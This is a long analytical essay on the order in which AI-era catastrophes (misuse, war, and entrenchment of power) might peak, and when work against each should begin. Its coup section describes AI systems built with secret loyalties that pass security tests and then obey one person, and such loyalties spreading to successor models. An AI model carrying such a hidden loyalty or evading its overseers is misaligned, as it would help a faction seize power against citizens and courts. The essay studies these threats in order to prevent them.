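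The last chance to prevent entrenchment can also come before anyone seizes power. Suppose a parliament lets the president replace the army with machines that obey only him. Nobody has carried out a coup, and he may leave the constitution alone for ten years. But if he decides to cancel an election, no one can stop him.

Suppose parliament approves the machines in the early phase, the president cancels the election in the middle phase, and his successor begins mass arrests in the late phase. Forecasters could date the entrenchment to any of the three phases. The definition of entrenchment suggests using the date when the last chance to prevent it passes, because that is when the group's hold on power becomes very hard to reverse. A hazard rate would count the catastrophe at that point. The word "afterwards" is accurate only if these last chances tend to pass after the contest between states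 has ended.

### Coups with obedient AI

A very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). Coups have so far needed the cooperation of many people. In August 1991 eight Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to take over the Soviet Union. On paper they commanded almost every armed unit in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

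Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could let plotters do without such people. In the first, a head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. This might look like ordinary modernisation, since drones do keep soldiers out of danger. The crucial detail would be whose orders the machines follow when the president and the courts disagree.

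AI developers could also build secret loyalties into their systems. The head of an AI company might supply the army with robots that pass every security test and then obey him instead of the army during a coup. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, one corrupted system could pass its loyalty on to the next generation with few people in a position to notice.

The last route is exclusive access, in which a few officials or executives might be the only people able to use AI with superhuman skill in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that a strategically skilled AI could search huge amounts of data for compromising information, exploit loopholes and play opponents off against one another, all without rest. A faction with such help could spend several years gaining power by mostly legal means, and need force only at the end,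 if at all.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. *Here Are The Pathways* describes AI-enabled coups as a newly formulated threat with little empirical research on it. Failed coups support the claim that human refusal matters, but they cannot show whether plotters could replace enough people without alarming the rest, or whether auditors could find a secret loyalty. Among other safeguards, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armies buy their systems from several independent companies, which would make an army harder to capture through any one of them.

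MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people could seize power with AI of intermediate ability, before AI could seize power by itself. An AI acting alone would have to acquire money, weapons and legal authority, and persuade or defeat everyone who objected. A president or defence minister already has much of this and needs AI only for what is missing, such as troops who will not refuse orders. The danger of a coup could therefore arise while leading states are still racing, before any of them has a decisive advantage.

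Taking power is easier than keeping it, however. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. Workers called a general strike, civil servants refused to cooperate, and the new government gave up within days. Plotters with intermediate AI might likewise capture a capital but still need its workers to run the railways, power stations and hospitals. The last chance to reverse the takeover would remain until the plotters could run these services without them.

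Rulers who seized power before AI could do all essential work would have the state's money and computing power to automate the rest. If that took five years, citizens could still strike successfully during that time, though surveillance might make a strike harder to organise each year. A coup early in the development of AI is therefore more likely to be reversible than a later one, unless the new rulers can hold on until their machines improve.

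### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process in which nobody has to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and films and ideas need human makers and audiences. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and new laws and cultural attitudes can then speed up the replacement of people.

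The US federal government, for example, gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, so it loses revenue if people stop earning. A government that drew most of its income from automated companies would lose much less. Elections might continue as before, but voters would have less to bargain with if politicians began to ignore them.

People's loss of influence has no single date. If the share of government revenue that came from taxes on people's earnings fell from 80% to 10% over 20 years, the threat of a tax strike would weaken each year, and nobody could identify the year in which it stopped mattering. Other kinds of influence would decline at different speeds. A court might lose its independence before workers lost the power to strike, or long afterwards.

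The harm could also be slow to appear. Many citizens of Qatar live very well, though they have little power over their rulers. The state pays for generous public services with gas revenue and charges them no income tax on their wages. People in an automated economy might be just as comfortable for decades and discover how little influence they had only when they wanted something their rulers did not want.

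If AI systems obey their owners, the influence that most people lose may pass to those owners. If that shift became impossible to reverse, it would be entrenchment without a coup. But the owners might lose influence too, if competition pushed them to hand more and more decisions to AI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. Each AI would still follow its instructions, but an owner whose instructions slowed it down would fall behind competitors. No group would then be in control, and the values that competition rewards would become hard to change.

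The best argument against the slow route is that people would have years to respond. Voters could tax AI companies and give everyone a share of the proceeds, and they could ask their own AI systems to warn them of trouble. These responses would work if formal rights remain effective after people's economic importance declines. Nobody has tested that in a country where machines do almost all the work, so the slow route is worth taking seriously even without a dramatic turning point. It also fits the three phases badly, because it could begin in the early phase and the last chance to stop it could pass at any time during the next two.

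### A coup in the leading state before it leads abroad

In one hypothetical case, a democracy is slightly ahead in AI. In year 2, its president equips the army with machines that obey only him. In year 3, he cancels elections. In year 6, his country gains a decisive advantage over its rivals, and by year 7 he is dictating laws to the rest of the world.

His own citizens lost their last chance in year 2 or 3. Foreigners lost theirs in year 6, and most of them felt no harm until year 7. Measured by the spread of tyranny across the world, entrenchment came after the contest between states. But the kind of regime that would win that contest depended on a procurement decision in year 2, when most analysts would still have been watching for cyberattacks or war.

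The share of the danger decided this early depends on how far ahead we look. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone captures the leading state before it dominates abroad, and a 30% chance that the state achieves dominance whoever rules it. There is then a 3% chance that it is captured first and later dominates as a tyranny, and a 27% chance that it achieves dominance with its democracy intact. If the dominant democracy then has a 0.5% chance of becoming a tyranny each year, this later route adds 2.6 percentage points to the risk of tyranny over 20 years and 10.6 over a century.

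Over the first 20 years of dominance, more than half of the total danger would therefore come from a coup that happened before the state led abroad. Over a century, that share would be only about 22%. Both figures depend on invented inputs, and a coup might change the state's chance of dominance, for example if its best engineers fled or its new ruler forced the country to invest more in AI. Still, the calculation shows that entrenchment could be the greatest danger in later years even though a large part of it was settled much earlier.

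### Several entrenched states in balance

In another scenario, no state ever gains a decisive advantage. Five great powers can all retaliate against an attack, and in each a small group controls an obedient army and an automated economy. The powers cannot conquer one another, and their populations cannot remove their rulers.

*What is lock-in* reports a definition by Jess Riedel under which values are locked in if a single agency with unchanging values makes the highest-level decisions for the world. Nothing here need be locked in by that definition, but all five populations live under entrenchment as defined so far, and this happened without any state pulling ahead. Entrenchment can therefore happen before the middle phase, or without one.

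Rivalry between the five regimes would give their populations some hope. Suppose each regime had a 1% chance of falling each year, independently of the others. Each would have a 37% chance of lasting a century, but the chance that all five did would be less than 1%. A country that freed itself could shelter refugees, publish the truth about its neighbours and perhaps help their citizens rebel. But if each regime's yearly chance of falling were only 0.01%, there would be a 95% chance that all five lasted the century. The regimes might also depend on the same AI supplier or surveillance methods, so that whatever made one secure would protect them all.

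Rival rulers also sometimes protect one another. After Napoleon's defeat, the monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia formed the Holy Alliance, and in 1849 the tsar sent an army to help Austria crush a revolution in Hungary. Five years later, during the Crimean War, Austria sided against Russia. Five AI-equipped regimes might cooperate against their own citizens for longer, because they could monitor one another more closely, but they would still have conflicting interests.

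War among the five would remain possible. If the chance of a catastrophic war were 0.2% a year, the chance of one within a century would be about 18%. Entrenchment would already have happened in all five, so it would no longer have a hazard rate. War could therefore have the highest hazard rate in the late phase while entrenchment did the most harm every day.

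## How events and policies in one phase change the next

Misuse, war and entrenchment can each make the others more or less likely, because governments respond to attacks and rivals respond to governments. A terrorist attack in year 2, for example, could change the chance of a coup in year 6. The invented examples so far mostly leave out these effects.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mass attack has a 10% chance of happening, and that later entrenchment has a 20% chance if the attack happens and a 5% chance if it does not. The overall chance of entrenchment is then 6.5%. Halving the chance of an attack would reduce that to about 5.8%.

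Now suppose that we halve the chance of misuse by restricting AI to a few trusted users, and that this adds two percentage points to the chance of entrenchment whether or not an attack happens. The chance of misuse falls by 5 points, and the overall chance of entrenchment rises by about 1.3 points, to about 7.8%. The restriction does far more good than harm if we use the death tolls assumed earlier, but more harm than good if we use the earlier weights for long-run value, which made entrenchment eight times as bad as misuse.

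### Four links between the dangers

After a mass attack, a government will want to know who might carry out the next one, and frightened voters may accept almost any method of finding out. The US Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The National Security Agency later relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, as Snowden revealed in 2013. AI would make such powers far more useful to a ruler. Barak points out in his essay on Windows on Theory that the laws limiting governments do not account for AI that can identify people in anonymous data or make serious decisions about millions of them automatically.

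But emergency powers do not always last. Most democracies lifted their covid stay-at-home orders within about two years, though the end of a pandemic is easier to recognize than the end of a terrorist threat.

A government may also restrict AI before any attack. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching them off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Officials worried that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. According to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, the company replied that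 the method exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

Restrictions keep a tool from criminals, but they also give the people who still have it, who may include those best placed to entrench themselves, an advantage over everyone else. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026) describes an earlier dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, and in March it labelled the company a supply chain risk. Outsiders cannot easily check what a restricted model can do, as Ee and Kraprayoon note, so abuse is also harder to spot.

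Restrictions may not entrench anyone, mainly because the advantage they give trusted users may be brief. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to eight months, trusted users would have to gain something lasting within that time, or also stop others from using the open models.

A large lead in AI can shorten a race, because rivals may give up and the leader has room to slow down and test its systems. It can also convince rivals that they are running out of time. Barak suggests that nuclear powers might be tempted to use their weapons before AI makes defences against them too good. Even ordinary security could add to the alarm. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal by the time AI lets it achieve two years of progress in one, which would hinder not only criminals but also any country that had relied on theft to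 keep up.

Frightened rivals may try to catch up instead of attacking. When only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union hurried to build its own. But it had little choice, since it could not have destroyed America's bomb factories.

War can lead to entrenchment whether or not anyone wins. A victor may be able to disarm every country that could have resisted it. If the fighting stops without a victory, the threat of another war gives each government a reason to keep its wartime censorship, secret courts and control of AI companies. Taiwan's government imposed martial law in 1949, as it was losing the Chinese civil war, and did not lift it until 1987.

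This link is weakest for the worst wars. A large nuclear war would probably destroy many of the chip factories, power stations and data centres that a ruler would need to replace soldiers and officials with machines. Survivors might live under brutal local rulers, but those rulers would still depend on people who could refuse to serve them.

### Control, distribution and the "hot mess"

Barak describes a conflict between control and distribution in how to respond to these dangers. Fear of cyberattacks and engineered pandemics is a reason to restrict powerful models, keep research secret and limit open models. But fear of concentrated power is a reason to give many people access and make governments and AI companies reveal how they use their own systems. He thinks neither extreme is likely to end well, and wants restrictions to target specific, measurable risks. He works at OpenAI, which profits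 from wide access to AI, though he writes that his opinions are his own.

Barak guesses that if AI turns out very badly, it will be through a combination of many causes, with no single one to blame. He calls this outcome a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and their opposition slows the construction of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their most lucrative customers. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does serious but not catastrophic harm. The US government panics and withdraws all new models from general use, so only AI companies and national security agencies have the best systems. China stops releasing open models and starts a secret project of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary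 advantage and strikes first.

Any single story with this many steps is improbable. If each of six steps had a 50% chance of following the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of less than 2%. But Barak's guess covers every combination that could end in disaster, and there are many. He gives no numerical estimate, and he expects AI to turn out well on the whole.

His example also shows a limitation of ranking dangers by hazard rate. The war at the end would count as a catastrophe, but the terrorist attack would not, because it did too little damage. Yet the restrictions, the secret race and the war might not have happened without the attack. Misuse could therefore rank below war in every phase even if it set off the war.

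### Measures that avoid the conflict, and what they cost

Some measures reduce one danger without obviously increasing another. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA makes an engineered pandemic less likely without anyone having to decide who may use a powerful model. Better defences against small groups also make it less likely that attacks will lead to emergency powers, because fewer attacks succeed.

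Installing defences in a hurry can itself do damage. On 21 October 2026, organisations around the world rushed to fix serious flaws that AI had helped researchers find in the programming language PHP. International Business Times UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that the emergency affected banks, airlines, government services and Wikipedia. The US cybersecurity agency told organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline until they could.

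In November, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and other organisations had failures within days of one another, and a fault in an air traffic network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, denied that this was a cyberattack and attributed the failures to institutions patching and upgrading old systems. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, said that nobody yet knew whether the failures had a common cause. If Clayton is right, defenders who have less time to test their repairs could cause some of the disruption they are trying to prevent.

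Some defences would also frighten other states. A missile shield that could stop every warhead would remove a rival's nuclear deterrent, whereas a new vaccine would threaten nobody. Defensive technology avoids the trade-off between preventing misuse and preventing war only if it protects people from small groups and leaves nuclear powers able to retaliate.

Stronger oversight of governments reduces the danger of entrenchment without giving everyone a dangerous model. Barak warns that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive, and may be unable to check the executive if it starts to act at the speed of AI. He wants oversight bodies to have strong AI too. An AI monitor could read far more documents than a human inspector. Officials might also be able to safely show it secrets they would never show an outsider, because its operators could erase its memory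 afterwards. But an obedient monitor protects citizens only if it takes instructions from someone independent of the people it watches.

Barak would also use AI to monitor how people use powerful models, with strict rules about what it may report and how long companies may keep the data. This would let more people use the models safely, but with less privacy. If a later government relaxed the rules, it would already have a working surveillance system.

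MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, while keeping frontier AI available to many parties. No single government could then easily control all of it. But there would be more sites to protect from thieves and saboteurs, and a rival outside the group might still feel threatened by the group as a whole.

### If decades of progress take a few years

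Oversight and defences take time to build, and a fast transition might not allow enough. To show how speed affects decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In their scenario, the United States bombs Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if the government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a much riskier course.

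Faster AI progress can make the phases overlap if some things speed up more than others. If everything sped up equally, the phases would only get shorter. Suppose that at a moderate pace, defences against misuse would mature in year 8 and one state would approach a decisive advantage in year 10. The early phase would end two years before the middle phase began. If AI advanced five times as fast but defenders worked only twice as fast, the state would approach its advantage in year 2, and defences would not mature until year 4. Between years 2 and 4, leaders would face a peak in misuse and the danger of war at the same time. They might mistake a terrorist's cyberattack for the start of a rival's offensive and have little time to find out who was responsible.

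MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that AI's total research effort could grow just over tenfold a year over the following decade if progress came only from scaling up and the accompanying software improvements. If AI also accelerated its own software research, they estimated that the effort could grow about 40-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

The faster scenario requires a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance. If one generation of AI researchers doubled performance but the next improved it by only 50%, the acceleration would soon stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought there was a roughly even chance that the loop would sustain itself.

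### Evidence that AI research is accelerating

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

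METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

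The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In deciding how much of the report to release, Anthropic faced Barak's choice between control and distribution. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argues that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

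Even people who see the private data can disagree about what it means. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A foreign government with less information could easily become alarmed too early or too late.

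Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. She starts from the fact that AI progress depends on computing power as well as software. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, computing power contributes just over two doublings a year and software just over three, about 5.3 in total. To double that total without faster growth in computing power, software would have to contribute about 8.5 doublings a year, 2.7 times as many as before.

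*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a similar range, with software progress two to three times faster. Cotra assumes that this progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If computing power is fixed, doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settles on about ten times the labour, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about 12 in informal polls, though people may overestimate how much a new tool helps them. Cotra writes that if the gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

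Others expected a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, estimated that the length of task AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, took up too large a share of computing budgets to keep growing so quickly. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, made a sceptical case in September, before METR published its findings. The November evidence weakens the claim that AI is not yet accelerating research, but it covers only one year at one company and cannot show that the acceleration will continue.

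The gap between the AI capabilities available to insiders and to the public can apparently widen without any government restriction. METR studied three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training since July. If a company's progress doubles in speed and other developers remain eight months behind it, their lag equals 16 months of progress at the old pace.

### If AI spreads slowly

Rapid progress in the laboratory may not quickly change the balance of power, because armies and factories take time to adopt AI. If AGI is still 15 to 30 years away, as Kreps estimated, rivals would also have much longer to copy what worked, so the leading state might never gain a decisive advantage.

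A long early phase has dangers too. If the risk of misuse stayed at 1% a year, the cumulative risk would be about 14% over 15 years, compared with 3% over three, though defenders might use the extra time to reduce the yearly risk. People might also respond less urgently if they lost political influence gradually.

Commercial adoption does not look slow so far. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But revenue reflects customers' willingness to spend, which is a poor guide to how soon a ministry could replace its officials with AI, or an army its soldiers.

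### Three other possible orders

Different speeds and policies could produce a different order from misuse, war and entrenchment.

| Order | Conditions that would favour it | A possible route |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment first | Leaders can replace the people they depend on before small groups can cause mass harm or foreign rivals take fright, and courts and legislatures cannot stop them | A government reserves the best AI for itself after a minor attack, then uses it against its opponents |
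| War first | Restrictions or practical obstacles keep misuse rare, while leaders already expect a large shift in power | States take over AI development, and a crisis over Taiwan becomes a war |
| All at once | AI advances much faster than defences, oversight and diplomacy | A mass attack, a sudden lead and a domestic power grab occur within the same two years |

At first, entrenchment is more likely to happen gradually than through a sudden coup, because a coup would require robots to replace soldiers. An elected government could expand its powers legally while most people worried about terrorists, especially if it could use AI that the opposition, the courts and the press did not have.

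War could come first without dramatic progress in AI. Nuclear weapons already exist, whereas the evidence that AI helps novices make biological weapons is still mixed. Successful restrictions on models would make this order more likely, since they would reduce the risk of misuse and might leave governments racing in secret.

All three dangers could peak together without being equal. In the earlier invented example, misuse and entrenchment each peak at 1.0% a year and war at 2.0%. If those peaks coincided from the start, war would rank first immediately and misuse would never lead. A very fast transition could therefore make the proposed sequence begin with war, even if misuse was as dangerous as the sequence claim assumes.

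## What the order implies for work done now

A good outcome requires avoiding all three catastrophes (misuse, war and entrenchment), whenever each would come. So even if misuse is the first danger to peak, it doesn't follow that people should work on it first and leave the other two for later. A world that suffers a catastrophe in the early phase may never reach the late one, but a world that gets through the early phase and then falls under a lasting tyranny has failed too.

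Suppose that the chance of failure is 6% for misuse, 9% for war and 13% for entrenchment, which are the rounded sums from the invented three-phase example. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

$$(1-0.06)(1-0.09)(1-0.13) \approx 0.744$$

or 74.4%. Now suppose that a project could cut one of these chances by a single percentage point.

| Chance of failure that the project cuts | Gain in the chance of avoiding all three |
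|---|---|
| Misuse, from 6% to 5% | 0.79 points |
| War, from 9% to 8% | 0.82 points |
| Entrenchment, from 13% to 12% | 0.86 points |

The gains are almost equal, and the largest comes from work on the last danger. Reducing one danger helps only if people also escape the other two, which is most likely when those two are small. The calculation doesn't include dates, so work on each danger would produce the same gain if entrenchment came first and misuse last.

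Removing a percentage point of risk may take less effort for one danger than for another. If the same effort could halve any of the three, halving misuse would add 2.4 points, halving war 3.7 and halving entrenchment 5.6. These differences also come from the size of each danger, not its place in the sequence.

The model leaves out two reasons to give early dangers more weight. It counts only the final outcome, but victims of a mass attack in year 2 would lose more years of life than victims of one in year 20. It also treats the dangers as independent, whereas an attack can lead to emergency powers that make entrenchment more likely. Otherwise, the order matters only because it affects how soon work has to start, how much people know when they do it, and what help they could get by waiting.

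### The latest date to start

Every piece of work has a closing date, after which finishing it would no longer help, and a lead time, which is how long it takes. The rule for timing is then

$$\text{latest start} = \text{closing date} - \text{lead time}$$

In the first of three invented cases, a group of hospitals needs a year to patch and replace its software, and a powerful hacking tool will be available to almost anyone at the end of year 3. In the second, two rival states need four years to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections, and after year 5 one of them will be too strong for a treaty to bind. In the third, governments need rules for dividing resources in space by the end of year 20. People would take ten years to work out the rules, but better AI, which experts expect in year 8, could do it in one.

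| Task | Closing date (end of year) | Lead time | Latest start (end of year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching hospital software | 3 | 1 year | 2 |
| Negotiating the treaty | 5 | 4 years | 1 |
| Space rules, without better AI | 20 | 10 years | 10 |
| Space rules, with better AI | 20 | 1 year | 19 |

Work on the treaty has to start a year before work on the software, even though the treaty addresses a later danger. Work on the space rules can wait for the better AI, but if that AI has not arrived by the end of year 10, people will have to start without it.

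AI may speed up only part of a task. Suppose six of the ten years needed for the space rules go to research and four to negotiations and votes. If AI cut the research to six months but didn't shorten the rest, the lead time would be four and a half years, and governments could not safely wait until year 19 to start.

The rule gives the latest time when starting is still useful, but the best time to start is often earlier. For example, a pandemic attack could come in any year, so there is no single deadline for protecting against one. If the risk of an attack is 1% a year and good air filters would halve it, installing them two years sooner reduces the total risk by about one percentage point.

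People can also underestimate lead times, especially for treaties. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), the philosopher discusses an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear bombers, but each needed proof that the other had done so. Somebody eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people have ideas like that only after working on a problem for a long time. A treaty on AI would need its own way to prove compliance, and the search for one is part of the lead time.

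### What to do early about a distant danger

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) considers whether an hour of work is worth more now or later. Ord's reason to wait is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a threat is, the less people can tell about its form, its likelihood and the best ways to prevent it. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have achieved more than research, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. If she had waited, she could have used that knowledge to choose better work.

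Ord sets four considerations against this:

- Course setting means finding out which direction to take. If a group is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, it wastes less effort the sooner it switches.
- Self-improvement means gaining lasting skill or influence. A student who takes a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who takes it at 50.
- Growth means using labour to get more labour. Ord thinks an hour spent early on persuading others to join a cause could produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
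- Serial depth means that some tasks have stages that people cannot do at the same time, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

He is least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knows suggest a head start of at most a couple of years.

Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research on a distant risk is worth less than a tenth as much now as later, and that work on growth or course setting is worth ten times as much now. He makes exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers.

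This reasoning supports different kinds of work on the three dangers. People can already see what an AI-assisted cyberattack looks like, so they lose little by working on defences directly. They know much less about how a ruler might use future AI to entrench himself. A detailed plan to stop him could easily be wrong, but judges, journalists and civil servants who understood AI would be useful whatever he tried. Nearsightedness is therefore a better reason to prepare for entrenchment in general ways than to ignore it.

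The case for direct work is stronger than it was in 2014 because less time remains for the available labour to grow. In 2014, experts' median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. Growth of almost 10% a year would multiply the available labour by ten over 25 years, but by only about 1.6 over five years.

Nobody knows how much time remains. Ord returned to the question in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay concerns "transformative AI", which Ord loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between three and 100 years from now.

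Such a wide range makes slow projects more attractive than they first appear. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. Even if the book would be worthless once transformative AI arrives, it keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that people whose best option would take five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time. But he also notes that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which gives direct work done now an extra advantage.

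Some planners give more weight to scenarios in which AI arrives soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each scenario from its "leverage", the expected impact of work if that scenario comes true. As an illustration, the forum essay *Timelines to what* takes the effectiveness of work if AI arrives between 2029 and 2036 as a baseline, then triples it if AI arrives earlier and cuts it to a third if AI arrives later.

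Suppose these three scenarios have invented probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. After weighting, they should receive 53%, 35% and 12% of the effort. The weights more than double the share for the earliest scenario and cut the share for the latest by more than two-thirds. But the essay adapts them from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and accepts that they could be completely wrong. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord agrees that work aimed at early scenarios is more concrete and more neglected, but he still recommends a balanced mix. That seems sensible because the answer depends heavily on weights that nobody can check.

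### When later AI can do the work

Some people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem worth working on today. They argue that no other preparation would matter if AI were misaligned, and that people could use aligned AI to solve everything else. On this view, people would hardly need to prepare for misuse, war or entrenchment if AI were obedient.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, for example, searching for new drugs by hand today will help patients only until that AI arrives. But they describe three conditions under which people should not leave a problem to later AI:

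1. The problem arises before AI can help with it.
2. The problem arises later, but an opportunity to deal with it closes early.
3. Early work changes when AI can help, what kind of help it gives or who receives it.

A seizure of power could meet the first condition. People who used moderately capable AI to take over a country would also control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use those systems to restore the old government.

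Opportunities to act can close early because precedents last. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Some human processes also stay slow even if research speeds up. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, and replacing one can take months or longer. If AI advanced very quickly, the people in charge at the start might still be there when it had transformed the world, and they would rely partly on what they had learned beforehand. Anyone who wants responsible leaders at that point has to help choose them in advance.

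The third condition is easy to overlook. A government could own excellent AI but be unable to use it in a crisis because of its own rules on procurement or data privacy. Officials could fix those rules now. Developers could also decide whether an AI adviser flatters a president or challenges his assumptions. Access matters most when AI is obedient, because AI that only a president and a few company heads can use does little to help the courts that are supposed to restrain them.

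People can sometimes delay a problem to gain more time to prepare for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems without wide approval. This would give everyone time to think, with AI's help, about how to govern such settlement. For nanotechnology, MacAskill and Moorhouse would instead delay most of the preparation, though they want at least a few people to develop expertise in it.

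Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and a colleague (2026), in *Which questions can't we punt*, draw a stricter conclusion for researchers who study AI strategy. They expect AI eventually to multiply the world's capacity for such research by 100, perhaps in about five years but possibly in as few as 1.5 or as many as 15. They argue that researchers should now concentrate on decisions that people have to make before then. They would postpone most work on coups that require very strong AI, but not work on nearer-term coups or on building coalitions against later ones.

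They are also unsure whether biological risks from AI, which the sequence claim puts first, will become serious during those years. Even if these risks become serious only later, work on defences might have to start in the early period, because filters and vaccine factories take years to build. *Which questions can't we punt* recommends a small investment even in questions that seem safe to postpone, in case they aren't.

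The help might also arrive too late. In a forum discussion of *Which questions can't we punt*, one participant argued that people working on a postponable question should plan specifically for that possibility. For example, researchers studying how to detect a secret loyalty in a military AI could look for methods that human inspectors can use without AI help.

*We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* makes the more radical objection that there is no time to solve any of these problems by research. It compares them to philosophical questions that have seen little progress in 300 years, and points out that solving one would leave all the others. It considers building human-level AI first and using it to work on the rest, but on balance prefers to pause AI development. Using human-level AI this way would not deal with misuse, because the AI would already have to refuse harmful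 requests and resist attempts to trick it.

This is a good objection to spending the next few years on a complete theory of what a good future would be, but a weak one to installing air filters or designing treaty inspections, which need engineers and negotiators more than philosophical breakthroughs. Partial success also helps. In the survival model, reducing any one danger by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by about 0.8 points, even if people make no progress on the others.

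### Agreements before anyone knows who will win

The most time-sensitive opportunity that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is a bargain between rivals who do not yet know which of them will be stronger. The United States and China could agree that whoever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer this because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance at everything.

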